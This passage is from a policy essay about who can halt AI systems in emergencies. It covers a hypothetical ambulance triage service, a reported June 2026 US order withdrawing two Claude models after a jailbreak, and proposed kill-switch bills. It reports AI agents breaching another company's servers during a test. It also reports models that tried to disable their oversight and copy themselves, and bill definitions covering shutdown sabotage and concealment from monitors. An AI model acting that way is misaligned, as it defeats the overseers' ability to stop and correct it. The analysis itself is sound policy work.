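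In all of these cases, people had alternatives. Airlines cancelled flights and used other aircraft, officials could investigate fraud in other ways, San Francisco had ordinary taxis, and Italians could use other chatbots. The cases therefore provide little evidence of what a regulator would do if a service could not run without the system. The grounding comes closest to that situation because it disrupted air travel for many months, but a cancelled flight is much less harmful than an unanswered emergency call.

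### Emergency orders and the courts

Governments also have emergency powers, which vary widely by field. Under the US Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can order a polluter to act, with the order lasting up to 60 days, if it is not practicable to go to court in time. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the employer and workers and recommend that the labour secretary ask a court for an order. A government that wanted to stop an AI system quickly would have to find an existing statute that applied, as the US did in June 2026 when it used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

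A broad emergency order may not survive in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court issued an injunction against the order, which it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the first order.

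A government that halted all AI triage because one product had failed could face a similar objection. Its case would be stronger if the products shared the faulty model, since the same fault could then affect all of them. To show that they shared it, the government would need to know which model each product used.

### Who could turn off the dispatch software at 3 a.m.?

Suppose six call-takers are on duty at the ambulance service at 3 a.m., and calls arrive at the usual night rate of 40 an hour. A call-taker sees the software give a low priority to a man who is not breathing, then finds two similar errors from earlier in the night.

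The shift manager can turn the software off at once if the service has given the manager that authority. If the written procedure requires a director's approval, the manager may spend 20 minutes trying to wake the director. The triage firm's night engineer can also turn it off, but may be reluctant to disable an emergency system without the customer's agreement.

Public authorities would probably act too late. The market surveillance authority may have nobody on duty, and the AI Act does not require it to keep someone on duty. Some courts have a judge available at night for urgent cases, but somebody would have to prepare a claim first. A Korean minister could request an emergency shutdown under Article 60, but somebody would have to tell the minister about the problem before morning.

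With the software off, the six call-takers can handle 36 calls an hour using question cards, so the queue grows by four calls an hour. The manager calls in two more trained people, who arrive at 5 a.m. By then, eight callers are waiting, and the longest wait is about 12 minutes, slightly more than the ten the service accepts. Eight people can handle 48 calls an hour and clear the queue by 6 a.m. A short queue is probably less dangerous than the software's errors, unless those errors are very rare.

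The shift manager is the only person in this case who can order the halt and also has to answer for the calls that follow. That is a good reason to give the manager the authority, because the manager sees the dangers of both the software and the queue. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a manager judged on waiting times may leave the software on too long, especially if the morning report will include the queue but not the software's mistakes.

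A regulator does not have that conflict, but it also doesn't have to find two extra call-takers. A health regulator with the necessary power could still take the queue into account, as the FAA did with aircraft already in the air. It could order the service to have staff check every call about breathing immediately, to have eight people at their desks by 5 a.m., and to turn off the software at that time.

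## When the supplier or its government switches the system off

A health regulator that halts triage software has to consider the callers who will then wait in a queue, because it is responsible to them. Parties with no responsibility to those callers can also halt the software. The model developer is responsible to its owners and direct customers, and a foreign trade ministry is responsible to its own government. A halt that such a party orders or carries out is imposed from outside.

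The same order can be an outside halt for one service and not for another. If an order from the American government disrupts ambulance lines in both the United States and Lyon, American voters can at least punish that government, while callers in Lyon have no vote in American elections.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

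Two days later Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says that the administration spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat.

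At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it cut off everyone, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The 90-minute deadline that some press reports attribute to the order came from the earlier phone call.

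The government may have wanted the total halt. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, officials used a rule about foreigners to stop Americans from using the models too.

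### The case for and against the order

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global (2026)). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic should have fixed the jailbreak or paused access, but had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated.

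Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of many of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

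The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. However, outside security experts also told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness. If they were right, the halt removed little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. The government could answer that a minor jailbreak in an unusually capable model may lead to a worse one, and that pausing a product three days after its release causes little disruption. That argument is reasonable, but nobody could test it properly while the government kept its evidence private.

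The legal basis was also doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted citizens of allied countries too. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best counterargument is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains another model on them.

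The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. One department could therefore stop a model worldwide in an afternoon, before the services that used it could object.

### A restart in stages

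On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Perez finds this kind of staged restart largely missing from AI laws.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks, although it presents some of these promises as a continuation of earlier work.

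It is hard to tell how strict the conditions were. A US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected Anthropic's first changes. Anthropic says the Center's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Unlike airlines when the 737 MAX returned to service, Anthropic's customers had no published list of required repairs, so they could not estimate whether they would need a fallback for days or months.

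### What the withdrawal disrupted

The clearest documented losses were among people who defend computer networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describe lost time and interrupted experiments, but no break-ins or failed services.

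Some organisations, including Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems, kept access to an earlier version called Mythos Preview. The order did not explicitly mention the preview (Techzine, *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*).

When the US order came, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to use Anthropic's Mythos but had no active access, as an ENISA official had confirmed before the order (Digital Watch, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless describes the agency as cut off. Techzine reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only and without the newer version 5.1. Both the order and months of negotiation over the terms contributed to the delay.

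There is no good evidence that an essential service failed, but the June suspension was an easy test because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. A service that had not yet upgraded would not have been affected. Customers whose software automatically adopts the latest model were the most exposed, a risk that National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* highlights.

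Suppose the hypothetical ambulance service is in France, and the triage firm has set its software to use the newest Claude model. The letter reaches Anthropic at 11:21 p.m. Paris time, and the model becomes unavailable at about 4 a.m. Eleven call-takers with question cards can easily handle the night calls. The service needs nine more people at the next peak, and again every day until the model returns.

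If the peak lasts four hours a day, nine people have to work a total of 648 extra hours between 13 and 30 June. A plan to borrow nine people from a regional pool for one bad evening would not cover that. The triage firm could shorten the disruption to a few hours by moving to an older Claude model, if it had recently tested that model on the recordings of cardiac arrests.

### What a supplier's contract lets it do

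Suppliers can also halt a system without any government order. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 let it suspend a customer if the law prohibited the service, if one of its own vendors cut it off, if it believed its systems were at risk, or if the customer broke its usage rules. It promised reasonable efforts to give notice, but accepted no liability for the customer's losses. It could also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice.

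Developers also retire old models to free computers for new ones. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model, and Amazon promised at least six months for models on its Bedrock service. Sixty days is enough time to replay 300 emergency calls through a new model, but it may be too short if the triage software is a medical device and a notified body has to approve the change.

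A supplier can restrict a model while leaving it on, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. That is better than no answer, but some answers may then come from a model the customer's auditor never tested.

Public bodies can negotiate better terms. Under FAR 52.237-3, a long-standing clause in US federal service contracts, the contractor acknowledges that the service is vital and must continue without interruption. If the agency asks in writing, the contractor must help with a handover for up to 90 days after the contract expires. The standard federal disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working during a dispute. In the EU, the Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch suppliers since September 2025. The customer doesn't have to give more than two months' notice,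 and the old supplier must normally keep the service running during a transition of up to 30 days.

None of these terms would let a supplier ignore an export ban. They also bind only the firm that signed the contract. If the triage firm promises the ambulance service 90 days' notice but the model developer can withdraw with only 30, the triage firm has to find another model for the remaining 60 days. A careful buyer would ask to see the developer's terms as well.

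Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies also want their contracts with AI vendors to give them more power to stop systems themselves.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

A supplier and a government may also disagree about what a model may be used for. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the defence department up to six months to phase them out. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

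Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Neither side had clearly won by June, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still described Anthropic as on a Pentagon blacklist. By then the government had made an exception for Mythos, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

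The department's concern was reasonable. An elected government is better placed than a private company to decide what its armed forces may lawfully do, and a commander should not have to ask a supplier's permission during an operation. But the law may allow uses that most people would consider abusive, and a company does not have to sell for every lawful purpose. The disagreement does the least damage if the two sides settle it before the customer depends on the model.

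The department gave itself six months to phase out the products, which implies that it needed time to replace them. The order in June gave Anthropic's other customers no time to do so. A waterworks in the same dispute would also have much less leverage than the Pentagon, because it could not threaten the supplier with the loss of an entire government's business.

### Ways to reduce the risk

An operator has four main ways to protect itself from an outside halt.

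| Response | Main cost | Would it have helped in June 2026? | Who could still stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting the same model in the operator's own country | Often higher prices and fewer models | Probably not | Operator, host, developer |
| A second supplier | Two contracts and repeated tests of both models | Yes, if the second model was ready | Operator; each supplier can stop only its own model |
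| An open-weight model on the operator's computers | Hardware, engineers and security updates | Yes | Operator, and authorities with power over it |
| Escrow | Fees, rehearsals and computers to run the copy | Only if a usable copy was already in the country | Mostly the operator, once it has the copy |

Domestic hosting keeps data under local law and can protect against a broken cable abroad. It would probably not have protected anyone from the June order, which depended on who used the models as well as where they ran. Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds too, so a customer renting it from one of them in a European data centre would also have lost access. Three days after the order, *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) called for greater European digital autonomy. In this case, that would have required a model that an American order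 could not withdraw, as well as local data centres.

A second supplier helps only if the operator keeps that supplier's model ready. The triage firm's instructions may work well with one model and badly with another, so the firm would have to replay the test calls whenever either model changed. Two American suppliers are also subject to the same government. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold in the same weeks, while the company had daily technical talks about its release. That delay affected only a new model, so OpenAI's existing models would still have been a useful fallback.

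With escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the software and releases it to the customer in circumstances set by the contract, usually the supplier's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the product. The contract would have to add government orders to those circumstances. Even then, the June letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States, so an American escrow agent could not lawfully have sent a copy to France. A developer is also unlikely to deposit its models' weights, because they would be so valuable to a thief. Putting the triage firm's own code, rules and instructions in escrow is more realistic, and would let another firm connect them to a different model.

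An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for others to download and run, gives the strongest protection against a shutoff because the operator already has a copy. American export rules also generally exempt software that is already widely available. But in 2025 a server with eight suitable processors cost roughly $300,000 or more, and a careful service would want two servers. Keeping one engineer on duty around the clock takes a staff of about five, whose salaries could use up much of what the ambulance service saved when it let nine call-takers go. Several services could share the engineers and servers, but they would all lose the model if the servers failed.

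A local copy is also harder for anyone else to stop, even with good reason. If a developer discovers that its hosted model mistakes some cardiac arrests for panic attacks, it can withdraw the model everywhere the same day. If two hundred ambulance services have downloaded the model, the developer can only publish a warning and hope they all read it. A health regulator could order them all to stop using the model, but it would first need to know who they were. An ambulance service that runs its own model should therefore tell the regulator which version it uses and provide a phone number that someone answers at any hour.

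## Proposed emergency powers to shut AI systems down

When the US government wanted two Claude models offline in June 2026, it used export law because no American AI law let it order a company to halt a system. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI a week earlier, but Perez points out that it named nobody who could stop a model already in use. Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to authorize such orders.

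The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

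### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the technology to others. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

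The revenue condition works badly for new models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" in the bill means one model, Anthropic would not have had to keep a switch for Fable 5 until 2027 at the earliest. Adding up the revenue from all of a company's large models would suit the bill's purpose better. Homeland Security could settle the point, because it would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

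Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to build the controls before they see the guidance.

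### What would justify an order

The Homeland Security secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of the four kinds of "covered incident" defined in the bill had occurred.

| Covered incident | Harm it must have caused |
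|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one | None |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown controls | None |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None |

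Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says the power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader, since only one of the four incidents requires any harm. Its examples of lost control include a system that behaves contrary to instructions "in a context relating to critical infrastructure". A large model that ignored one instruction at a waterworks could arguably meet that definition without causing any harm.

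The department could issue an order only after an incident had happened, so the power is also narrower than its supporters suggest. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says it would let the government act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, but credible risk is only one of the matters the department must consider when it writes its rules. If engineers found that a model was likely to disable hospital networks, but it had not yet done so or shown any of the other listed behaviour, the department would have to wait or use another law.

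The bill also excludes anything that happens within red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach of Hugging Face in July began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could fairly argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents entered another company's servers. The bill fits the June case less well, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing Fable 5 and nobody showed that the model had pursued a goal of its own. The sponsors say their bill deals with the problems behind both cases, but it might not have authorised an order in either.

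### After an order

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm that it had obeyed, all "as soon as practicable". It would not have to warn anyone before the model stopped.

Homeland Security would then have to verify that the company had complied, through an audit, an inspection, operating data or another forensic review. This check would not assess whether the order had been wise. The department would also have to tell Congress why it issued the order, what actions it required and which company was involved, but not how the order affected public services. Non-public information from the company would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom of information laws, which would make it harder for a utility to learn why its supplier's model had stopped.

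A company that disagreed with an order could petition the department within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The department would have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the petition would be treated as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Keeping the order in force makes sense in an emergency, because otherwise a company could delay a shutdown by objecting. However, only the company could use these procedures, so an ambulance service that lost its triage software would have no right to petition, even though it could wait a week for the department's answer.

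The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for a restart. A company could presumably repair its model and ask the department to lift the order, but the department would not have to tell the company which repairs would be enough.

Most violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions, such as defying an order, up to $20 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the higher maximum would exceed two weeks' revenue from the technology. A company that made $50 billion a year from it would earn that much in under four hours. The attorney general could also sue, which would probably worry the larger company more than the fine.

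Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore find during an emergency that its shutdown control was broken, repair it three weeks later and owe no penalty. The bill does not require shutdown drills, though the department could require them in its rules.

### A waterworks and an ambulance service under the bill

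The bill would almost never cover a utility's own control model. A small dosing model like K-water's would probably meet none of the criteria for coverage, even if a town could not produce safe drinking water without it. The outcome would be different for the parties in the hypothetical ambulance case.

| Party | Would the bill cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Waterworks with its own dosing model | No | Training cost far too little, and the utility does not sell the model |
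| Ambulance service | No | It uses the software but does not offer it to others |
| Triage firm | Almost certainly not | It would need to earn $500 million from the technology |
| Cloud host | Possibly | It offers the model to others, but may not earn enough from it |
| Model developer | Probably | It sells access to an expensive model on a large scale |

Leaving the waterworks out of the proposed emergency powers does little harm if its staff can switch off the dosing model and run the plant without it, because they don't need a federal official to tell them to. If they can't run the plant without the model, a power to order a shutdown wouldn't help them, and the fallback that Montana's legislators dropped from their bill would be far more useful.

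The ambulance service is in a worse position, because an order to the developer could stop its software even though the bill places no duty on the service. The bill does not let the department give orders to the triage firm, so the department would have to go to the developer, whose switch affects many more people. If the running copy is in a cloud host's account, the department might also need a separate order for the host, which the bill allows only if the host earned enough from the model.

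The bill addresses the danger to public services only at the rulemaking stage. When the department writes its rules on shutdown controls, it must consider the risk that using those controls "could disrupt critical infrastructure". An emergency order, however, has to be proportionate only to the nature and immediacy of the incident. An official could therefore follow the text exactly without considering who relies on the model.

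Suppose the model behind the triage software has started breaking into other companies' computers but still prioritizes patients accurately. Shutting it down would protect those companies, but the ambulance service's callers would be among those harmed. If the developer could instead disable the model's ability to run code on other machines, the triage software might work as before, since it only needs text.

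Suppose this isn't possible and the department orders the developer to cut capacity, leaving the triage firm enough for 60 calls an hour. The eleven call-takers would spend 300 of their 660 working minutes each hour on those calls, and could handle another 36 calls with question cards in the remaining 360. At the busiest time of day, the queue would grow by 24 calls an hour, compared with 54 in a full halt. When the extra staff arrived two hours later, 48 callers would be waiting instead of 108.

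The department could choose such a measure under the bill, and CISA would probably think of it, because protecting infrastructure is part of its job. A court might reject an order if officials had ignored thousands of emergency calls in issuing it. But requiring officials to consider essential services before every order would be safer, and Congress could add that requirement in a sentence.

### The other proposals

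Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require companies that sell advanced models in the United States to build in a kill switch. The companies, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. Congress took a similar approach in 1893, when it required railways to fit continuous brakes to interstate trains so that the driver could control the speed, but left the driver to decide when to use them.

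On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Lieu and Moran's thresholds partly address Paul's concern, since a small firm that makes prescription software would not need a switch. However, the firm's product could still stop working if it ran on a large model that was shut down.

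The Stop Rogue AI Act deals more with finding AI agents than with halting them. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on 9 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. These guidelines would help an operator that wanted to stop an agent but did not know which of its passwords the agent was using, though they would not give anyone the legal power to order a halt.

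The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before any harm occurred, but the power is aimed at companies developing AI, whereas public services depend on models already in use. The bill would also require audits and let a new Commerce official license independent organisations to assess companies, which could give the government better evidence for an order. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new audit duties for developers. According to a summary Trahan released on 19 November, it would instead keep state laws that protect people better, which might include the audits Illinois plans for 2028.

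In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. Oregon has instead turned to its own purchasing. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in September 2026 Governor Tina Kotek ordered work on safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including independent safety reviews and consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. Purchase conditions can apply to a cheap dosing model as easily as to a famous chatbot, so they could suit public services better than a $100 million threshold. But Oregon has so far promised only to consider the switch, and the order may not affect what towns and private utilities buy.

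| Proposal | Who could order a halt under it | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Paul blocked fast passage in the Senate on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Sponsors announced it on 9 September and had not introduced it a week later |
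| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Commerce secretary, over development | Trahan summarised changes on 19 November, without new bill text |
| Oregon executive order | Nobody yet; the state could require a switch when it buys AI | In force since 23 September |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties expected little from Congress in the autumn. Lieu is more hopeful, and said in November that Congress could pass his bill in the lame-duck session, between the election and the arrival of new members on 3 January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, but Lieu could reintroduce his, and he would be well placed to promote it because he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

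### Would companies stop in time on their own?

Lieu and Moran point out that no federal law requires a developer to keep a working way to intervene, and they say powerful systems can resist people who try to stop them. They argue that the government needs clear authority to compel a company that cannot or will not act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, includes support from Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to other servers.

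Companies can usually stop an ordinary hosted model, as Anthropic did in June, but in most of the incidents Perez examined, nobody had stopped the system. A company that halts a popular model loses revenue at once, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on other people. That conflict of interest is a better argument for letting an outside body halt models than the claim that companies are unable to do so.

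Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network and supports the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies already have a good commercial reason to build in a shutdown capability, and the law is needed mainly to let someone else order a shutdown. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, though voters could support that without wanting Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

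Officials also need to know which company runs a system before they can order it shut down. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, the department could not have known whom to order. Better records of who runs which agents, which the Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to encourage, would have been more useful that week than a new shutdown power.

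### Could the power do more harm than good?

Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street Institute thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use the power quickly enough in a real emergency and much more likely to misuse it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he also predicts that companies will do only what the rules require instead of competing to be safer. He calls the result "a sort of false baseline of safety".

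The misuse argument is serious, partly because the bill's definitions are so broad. An administration that disliked a company could look for one occasion when the company's model disobeyed an instruction in a "high-stakes context". Thierer also raises freedom of speech, since people use these systems to write and to find information. According to the article, Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010, but the effort failed partly because it would have given the government so much control.

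The sponsors can reasonably answer that the government already got two models taken down worldwide in June with a confidential letter. Lieu and Moran's bill would require a defined incident, consultation with two other officials, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court, which are better limits than those on the June letter. But the bill leaves the export powers in place, so a future administration could still send a letter to avoid the new procedure. For the bill to reduce the risk of misuse, Congress would have to restrict such letters too.

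Thierer's worry about a false baseline is less convincing. A legal minimum doesn't stop a company from doing more, and the sponsors complain that there is no minimum now. He would have a stronger case if the rules kept companies on one design after engineers found a better one. The bill partly avoids this by listing what a company must be able to do and leaving the technical standards voluntary.

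He also argues that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so American developers would be at a disadvantage. The US House of Representatives text does not limit coverage to American companies, and a Chinese developer that earned enough from its model could meet the definition. However, an order would be harder to enforce in China, and copies of an open-weight model would keep running on other people's computers. For large American companies, the extra cost may be modest, since most can already cut off access to their hosted models.

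The same article presents the bill as a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, but the draft that Lieu's office published is dated 13 July. The breach may have sped up the bill's introduction, but most or all of the text was written before the public knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Foreign services have their own reason to worry about misuse. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that foreign governments were growing wary of Washington's control over American models, and cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back against talk of a kill switch on American technology. An ambulance service in Lyon would be entitled to notice after an order, where practicable, but American officials would not have to consider the effect on its callers. Still,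 a published procedure with defined triggers would let the service plan somewhat better than it could in June.

### Who decides, what stops and when it is justified

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. This objection applies to some current proposals more than others.

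Lieu and Moran would let the Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA, decide whether to shut down an AI system, while Kennedy would leave the decision to the company. Both proposals are clear about who decides, but having several proposals at once creates confusion. If Congress passed both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, two departments could give the same developer different instructions at the same time.

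It is much less clear what an order would shut down. "Shut down such technology" might mean only the newest version of a model or every version, and it might or might not cover copies in a cloud host's accounts. If only the newest version had to stop, the ambulance service might be able to switch to an older model after an afternoon of testing, but otherwise it could spend weeks using question cards. The bill requires orders to be proportionate, which would push officials towards the narrower meaning, but an order should still list the versions and hosts it covers.

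The objection is strongest on justification. People can check whether there were ten deaths or $100 million in damage, though they may argue over what caused the deaths. "A goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" sets no such threshold. Language models often do things nobody intended, most of them harmless. The drafters may have kept the definition broad because they could not predict how a dangerous system would behave, which is a real difficulty. They could keep that breadth and also require a serious risk of harm, so that a drafting tool that merely ignored an instruction would not qualify.

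### More than one switch

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes halting an AI system sound like an engineering problem, when the harder problem is deciding who may halt what, on what evidence and on whose knowledge. He proposes one layer of reform to make it more likely that people can stop a dangerous system, and another to prepare for when they can't.

For the first layer, he would require everyone who could halt an agentic system to maintain the ability to do so. In the ambulance case, this duty would fall on the service, the triage firm, the host and the developer, not just the one company that meets a revenue threshold. The service could then turn off its own software without waiting for the developer, and the host could stop a copy that the developer can't reach. But more switches would also create more chances for an accident or an attacker to stop software that is working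 well. Such a law would also have to specify who acts first, or the triage firm might be switching to an older model while the host was closing its account.

Perez would also create an emergency authority to order interruption at the "infrastructure layer", meaning the computing that AI systems run on, not waterworks or power lines. Under the House bill, the government can give an order to a host only if the host meets the definition of a covered company. An authority like the one Perez proposes would work better for stopping an agent whose owner had disappeared or refused to act. It would also be more dangerous if used carelessly, since one data centre may serve hundreds of customers. Cutting a building's power would still have the same practical limits.

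Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a halt depends. The House bill lets Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony, but gives outside evaluators no right to evidence. It also relies heavily on the developer to report incidents, and allows up to 15 days after the developer becomes aware of one. The ambulance service may learn from hospitals much sooner that something is wrong. Perez's question about whose knowledge counts matters here because, under the bill, the service could telephone CISA like anyone else, but nobody would have to act on the call or even record it.

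The second layer rests on his view that failure is normal in complex, tightly connected systems, so lawmakers should expect some halts to fail. He calls for redundancy and for non-AI fallbacks, such as question cards or a fixed dosing rate, which a service needs even when a halt succeeds.

This is the most expensive part of the proposal for public services, and much of the cost would fall on bodies that do not make AI. The developer may already have most of the controls it needs, but the ambulance service would have to pay nine people every year to be available at the peak, in case of an order that may never come. Congress could use a levy on companies that sell AI to essential services to cover part of this cost. The companies would probably pass some of the levy on to their customers, but the price of the software would then include some of the cost of doing without it.

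## What evidence should justify a halt

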